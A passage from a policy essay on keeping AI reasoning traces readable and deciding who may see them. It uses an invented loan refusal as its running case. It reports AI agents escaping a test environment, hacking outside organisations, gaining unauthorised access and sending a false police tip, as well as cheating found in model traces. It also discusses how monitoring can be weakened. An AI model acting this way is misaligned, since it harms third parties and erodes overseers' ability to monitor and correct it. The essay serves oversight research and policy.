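But Korbak and colleagues worry about legal risks as well as reputational ones. Losing a discrimination case because of a single trace might do more to change a lender's behaviour than thousands of mildly embarrassing traces online. Courts can often order companies to produce relevant documents anyway, so some of this pressure probably exists already.

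How much pressure remained would depend on what a trace could be used to prove. If a court treated the remark about a high-default area as an admission of discrimination, every lender would want an agent that never writes such remarks. But a court might instead treat the remark only as a reason to have the lender rerun the application with a different postcode. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the remark would do the lender little harm. If the rate changed, the lender would be liable because of the postcode's effect, not because of the remark.

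For this to work, a trace that doesn't mention the postcode must not protect the lender. A regulator could order the same tests at random, including for lenders whose traces show no problems, so that lenders would gain very little by tidying up the reasoning. Regulators could also ask developers for their models' monitorability scores. Lenders would then have a reason to prefer models with informative traces, because uninformative traces would lead to more testing.

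### The dispute over recurrent depth

All of this assumes models keep reasoning in readable text. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is called recurrent depth, and models that use it are also known as looped Transformers.

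In a standard Transformer, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers before the model writes the next one. A model with recurrent depth runs some of these layers repeatedly. If a model has 40 layers and runs 20 of them three times, each token goes through 80 rounds of processing instead of 40, and the reasoning trace records none of the extra rounds. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that this can save a good deal of computing power, but that part of the model's reasoning is then no longer in natural language.

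Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless" and noted that reading traces had been one of the only ways to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about further development of its technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, whose biggest concern was that developers would scale up the hidden reasoning until models did almost all their reasoning without text. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor, but he said OpenAI could destroy monitorability if it took the technique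 further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to preserve trace monitoring since its first reasoning models. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in the architecture. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues warned about architectures of this kind. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns such reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

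OpenAI's documents do not settle whether architectural changes made Astra harder to monitor. The company is "quite confident" that such changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but this does not rule out that they contributed to the drop in monitorability. OpenAI attributes that drop mostly to shorter traces, along with less need and less tendency to put reasoning into words. Extra processing between tokens could plausibly reduce the number of words a model needs, but so could better training. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questions whether looped Transformers have anything to do with hidden reasoning traces.

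The critics therefore haven't shown that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor. Their worry about precedent is more convincing, because the technique itself doesn't limit how many loops a developer can add. A company that finds loops cheaper than written reasoning will be tempted to add more.

Even modest progress in this direction could matter to the loan applicant. Refusing a loan under a short policy doesn't require much reasoning, so a model could soon do it with little or no text. A right to the trace would then give the applicant little or nothing to read. The lender could still rerun the application with a different postcode, since that test needs only the agent's decisions.

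### Accountability without readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They begin with the year's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

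The false tip shows why monitoring an agent's actions alone may not be enough. The agent might have believed the tip, followed an instruction it found online, or written the tip to achieve some other goal. The police would receive the same message in each case, but the developer would have to fix a different problem, and an investigator might judge the developer's precautions differently.

Readable reasoning matters less where legal liability depends on a decision's effects. If an agent refuses more people from one postcode and the lender can't justify this, a court may be able to hold the lender responsible without knowing how the agent reasoned. But without readable reasoning, the lender would still find it harder to notice and correct the problem.

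### Policies to keep traces readable

Developers could agree that readable traces are valuable and still give them up. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem. If reasoning without text is cheaper, a developer that keeps readable traces may lose customers to one that doesn't, even though everyone might be better off if all developers kept them.

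The remedy depends on how much a developer gives up to keep traces readable, compared with the benefit to society. Delaney and colleagues call this the monitorability tax. If the tax is low, voluntary agreements between companies may be enough. If it is high, domestic law or international agreements may be necessary, along with ways to verify that developers comply. After the news about Astra, the AI commentator Mowshowitz, quoted by Slashdot, also suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom".

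Some measures make sense whatever the trade-offs turn out to be. Delaney and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results, governments to prepare to verify compliance, and outside researchers to develop monitoring for new kinds of models in case readable traces disappear. The Frontier Model Forum also favours published evaluations, and asks developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until other methods give similar insight into models. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could return to an earlier version of a model if it becomes less monitorable during training.

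These proposals would mostly inform experts and regulators, not applicants. Applicants could still receive specific reasons, and even extracts from traces, provided that the developer doesn't train the model to produce traces that would be harmless in court. A published monitorability score could help show whether the developer was doing this. If monitorability fell sharply after a disclosure law took effect, and fell less in models the law didn't cover, this would support the argument against disclosure, which currently lacks such evidence.

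Voluntary commitments are still vague. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research. The company says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but its system card does not quantify that limit. As an alternative, it is investigating how to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted by Henry, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques of this kind "struggle on today's important behaviours".

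## Who should see which reasoning

Tiered access gives different people different parts of the record. The lender in the invented case, for example, could tell the applicant why it refused the loan, let a regulator read the full trace, and publish only yearly figures. The right access for each reader depends on why they need the reasoning, what they can check with it, and what harm disclosure could cause.

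### What each reader needs

The table lists eight possible readers of the trace in the loan case.

| Reader | What they need it for | What they can check | Main risk of giving them the trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Correcting facts, planning, deciding whether to complain | Facts about their own life, such as the employer's move | They may take it for a full account, and it may name other people |
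| Lawyer or adviser | Turning a suspicion into a legal claim | Whether the letter fits the policy and the trace | They learn thresholds that they could use for other clients |
| Lender's human reviewer | Deciding the application again | The documents, for example by phoning the employer | They may defer to the agent's argument |
| Auditor | Judging the lender's whole process | Whether letters match records across many files | They handle many people's private data, and the lender usually pays them |
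| Regulator | Finding patterns and ordering changes | The same, with the power to demand new tests | A leak would expose many applicants |
| Court | Deciding one dispute | Evidence that both sides can challenge | Private facts may come out in open court |
| Outside researcher | Learning how models behave in general | How often traces omit what changed a decision | Copying of the model, exposure of applicants |
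| Public | Judging whether to accept such systems | Very little about any single file | Copying, exposure, and pressure to tidy up traces |

The applicant knows about the employer's move but sees only one file, while the regulator can compare thousands. An adviser falls between them. Someone at a debt charity who sees 30 refusals from the same lender might notice, without reading any reasoning traces, that most of the applicants lived in two postcodes.

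The lender's reviewer doesn't need the whole trace. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who read an AI system's reasoning made less use of knowledge the system lacked. The lender could therefore have one employee decide the application again from the documents and the applicant's new evidence, and another read the trace to find out what went wrong with the agent.

Outside researchers can learn a good deal from invented applications, which contain no real person's bank statements. The public needs traces least, because a stranger who reads that an address "doesn't match the company register" can't tell whether the agent was right.

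### Three positions on access

One position is that the businesses and officials who rely on a model should see its full reasoning. Asimov Addendum, a newsletter from the Social Science Research Council, argued in June 2025 that businesses using AI in critical applications should get full reasoning traces. It also argued that safety researchers should get enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and that regulators should be able to audit high-risk decisions. It did not ask developers to show everyone a model's full reasoning, which DeepSeek had done with R1.

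The best argument for showing the lender the full reasoning is that the lender has to answer for the refusal. A lender that receives only a summary can't tell whether it omits the postcode, and Asimov Addendum noted that no tools existed to assess how faithful such summaries were. The main weakness is that someone who wants to copy the model can also open a business account. The proposal also barely addresses the people affected, who would benefit only if the lender passed on what it read. A lender that finds the remark about a high-default area has an obvious reason not to disclose it.

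A second position is that the affected person should get reasons and an authority should get the fuller record. The EU's top court chose roughly this arrangement for disputed trade secrets. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, makes a good case for giving affected people reasons in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. One who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve can dispute that count, the way the employer applied the rule, or what it inferred from the figure, all without seeing a reasoning trace.

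The weakness is that somebody at the authority has to read the traces. If a regulator opened a random 200 of the lender's 20,000 refusals each year, an applicant who didn't complain would have a 1% chance that anyone outside the lender read their trace. Applicants who receive the most misleading letters may also be the least likely to complain.

The third position is that no trace should leave the developer. This offers the most protection against copying and against pressure to make traces presentable. The lender can still change the postcode and run the agent again to see whether the decision changes, but somebody has to think of testing the postcode first. An agent could respond to hundreds of details in a file, and a remark in the trace may be the only clue to which one matters. Outsiders would also have to accept the developer's account of its own models.

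Large developers follow the third position inconsistently. They withhold reasoning traces from most customers but have shown them to selected evaluators, whose experience gives some idea of how well restricted access works.

### What evaluators learned behind closed doors

Most of this experience comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. None of it concerns loans. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early example, in which METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating.

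In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence METR published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A review in October showed that access to private information can change a reviewer's assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They read the internal version of the company's August report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's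 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to know it. The loan applicant is in the same position if the summary omits the postcode.

Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's report, so they could easily have missed problems its staff had overlooked. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

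METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that between August and late October, METR interviewed researchers and received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

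Brinsa gives an example of what the public missed. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it thought the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence may have been true, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. A refusal letter could also sound too certain if it stated as fact that a document was false when the trace reads "forged? or they moved".

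Under its agreement, METR could always disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Similar disclosures would be worth having for loan applicants. A lender that gives an applicant part of a trace could be required to say that it removed something and whether the removed part affected the refusal. The applicant would then know when to ask an authority to review what was removed.

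Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

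Some critics think access by invitation is worthless as a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR conceded in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game them.

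"Worthless" seems too strong, since METR published an unfavourable view of Anthropic's monitoring while Anthropic held a veto. But the point about revocable access is right, because a reviewer who could lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one, and readers can't tell whether this has happened. For decisions about people, an authority should therefore have the legal power to get access without the lender's or developer's consent.

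### Evaluators' access under European and American rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring developers to give outsiders access to reasoning traces. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet such obligations.

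Developers that sign the chapter promise to give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to a released model's chains of thought, where these exist. They must offer similar access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. For the main evaluations, which are required before release, testing teams should also get chains of thought and data on the model's internal activity where appropriate. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

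The chapter also limits developers' control over what evaluators publish. After release, a developer can't normally delay or block evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is much better for the public than a veto, but the chapter doesn't define "adequate", and each developer writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. A model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one is exempt.

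The EU's AI Office gets more than the evaluators do. A developer must send it an unredacted report on each model, unless national security law requires redactions. The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. One suggested item is whether the model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read. The public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission's enforcement powers, including access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

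Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act instead requires large developers of advanced models to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

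An auditor's access to reasoning traces would depend on what the developer has promised. If its published safety framework relies on a monitor that reads traces, an auditor can hardly test the monitor without reading some of them. If the framework doesn't mention traces, the developer could argue that the audit doesn't require them.

According to Carahsoft, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. A private auditor may therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law. The EU's arrangement seems better, because an authority that receives only a redacted report has to trust the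 company's redactions.

Congress is also considering audits. According to DLA Piper, two legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. If Congress borrowed Illinois's phrase about necessary materials, developers and auditors could have the same argument about traces. If Congress wants auditors to read reasoning, it would do better to name reasoning in the law, as the EU code does.

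The Illinois audits and the EU chapter mostly concern catastrophes. The EU chapter lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, though developers must also consider discrimination when they look for other risks. An evaluator with this access might learn that a model's reasoning often omits postcodes. Neither regime would give the trace of the invented refusal to the applicant, or even to the lender.

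### When the lender never receives the trace

If the lender rents its model from another company, it has to answer for a refusal even though that company holds the reasoning. A lender that receives only a summary can't show the full reasoning to an authority.

The developer may not have the trace for long either. Suppose it deletes its logs after 30 days. The applicant asks for an explanation a week after the refusal, and the lender takes the full month that the GDPR normally allows. The developer will have deleted the trace by the time the applicant reads the answer and decides to complain.

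One solution builds on the encrypted traces that some developers already return with an answer. The lender could store the encrypted trace with the loan file, and the developer could keep the key and decrypt the trace when an authority or court orders it. The lender then couldn't read the trace or use it to train a competing model, and the developer couldn't delete it. The traces would need stronger protection than they have now, since researchers have decoded some of them. The developer would also have to keep its keys for as long as applicants can complain.

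The lender's contract could cover the rest by requiring the developer to answer an authority's questions within a fixed time and to give notice before it retires a model. For the question about the postcode, access to the exact model matters more than access to the trace, because nobody can repeat the decision without the model. If the developer won't promise to keep the model available, the lender could test a random sample of refusals on the day it makes them and store the results.

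A lender that can't get such terms could run an open model on its own machines, or have employees decide every application the rented agent doesn't approve.

### Records, reruns and penalties

Tiered access fails if the record is incomplete. To reproduce the refusal, the lender needs the application, its instructions to the agent, the policy in force that day, the exact version and settings of the model, and the information the agent looked up. That information is easy to forget. If the employer updates its entry in the company register a week later, an agent that consults the live register will find that the addresses match. It may then approve the loan, and the reviewer won't know why the agent first refused it.

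The lender should keep records of approvals as well as refusals. With only the refusals, a regulator could see that the lender enforced the twelve-month rule against people in one postcode, but not that it ignored the rule in another. If each record takes up five megabytes, 20,000 of them take up 100 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the greater concern, because the records contain bank statements. Signatories of the EU code must keep some technical documents for ten years, which would be too long for a refused loan. The period in which an applicant can complain or sue is a better guide.

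The lender should also store its reasons before it sends the letter. Courts often refuse reasons added later, but to do so they need to know which reasons came first. The lender could send the regulator a hash of each record, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can read the record from the code, but if someone later changes a word, the code will no longer match the record.

Contestability recommends that an explanation separate the factors that produced the system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. The invented lender could record these in separate fields. For an automatic refusal, the first might contain the postcode, and the second might be empty because nobody had considered the application. The lender should not send the refusal letter while the second field is empty. Thornhill also wants a record, made at the time, of what a human reviewer considered, which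 would make it harder for the lender to pass off a quick signature as a review.

When a reviewer reruns a case with one fact changed, the number of runs they need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect:

Standard error of the difference = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs of each version. If the agent refuses 70% of the time with one postcode and 65% with the other, 700 runs of each give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The 5-point gap is twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. At five cents a run, the 1,400 runs would cost 70 euros, which is affordable for disputed refusals but not for every application.

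The lender shouldn't be the only one to choose which fact to change, because it could pick one it knows is harmless. The applicant's adviser could name the fact, the lender could run the test, and the regulator could repeat a few tests to check the lender's figures.

A court can let a lawyer read a document on condition that the client never sees it. Such confidential inspection works for a scoring formula. It works badly for the employer's letter, because the lawyer would know the address was a problem but couldn't ask the applicant whether the employer had moved. Confidentiality should therefore cover the lender's methods and other people's data, but never facts about the applicant that the applicant might be able to correct.

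Finally, giving false reasons has to cost a lender more than it saves. If an accurate letter costs two euros more to prepare than a false one, and the regulator checks 1% of letters, the penalty must be above 200 euros (2 ÷ 0.01) to make honesty cheaper, even if a check always exposes a false letter. The regulator should compare the letter with the whole record, including reruns, so that it can penalize a false reason even when the trace repeats it. A lender that has lost or deleted a record should face at least the same penalty as one whose record proves the letter false.

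### One possible design for the invented loan

The second position, which gives reasons to the person and the record to an authority, seems best for decisions like this one, provided the authority can act without waiting for a complaint. The table shows one possible design. It gives the applicant slightly more than reasons, because the remarks about the letter and the postcode concern the applicant, who is also the person most likely to act on them.

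| Who | What they get | When | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | A letter with every separate ground for refusal and any document in doubt | With the refusal | None |
| Applicant | The passages of the trace about them | Within a month of asking | The lender removes other people's data, and says whether anything it removed affected the refusal |
| Lawyer or adviser | The same passages, and the result of a rerun with one fact of their choice changed | Within a month of a complaint | The applicant agrees; the lender's thresholds stay confidential |
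| Lender's reviewer | The application, the disputed fact and any new evidence, without the agent's argument | When the applicant objects | The reviewer can approve the loan and records what they considered |
| Auditor | A random sample of complete records, including approvals | Every year | No financial interest in the lender; the regulator gets the unredacted report |
| Regulator | Any record, any rerun, and encrypted traces that the developer unlocks | At any time, with or without a complaint | A legal power that neither company can revoke; secure storage |
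| Court | The full record of the disputed refusal | During the case | The judge decides what stays confidential |
| Outside researchers | The agent's decisions and traces on invented applications | After the regulator approves a project | No real applicants' data; the lender can delay publication only briefly |
| Public | Refusal rates by area, rerun results and the number of false letters found | Every year | Groups large enough that nobody can identify an applicant |
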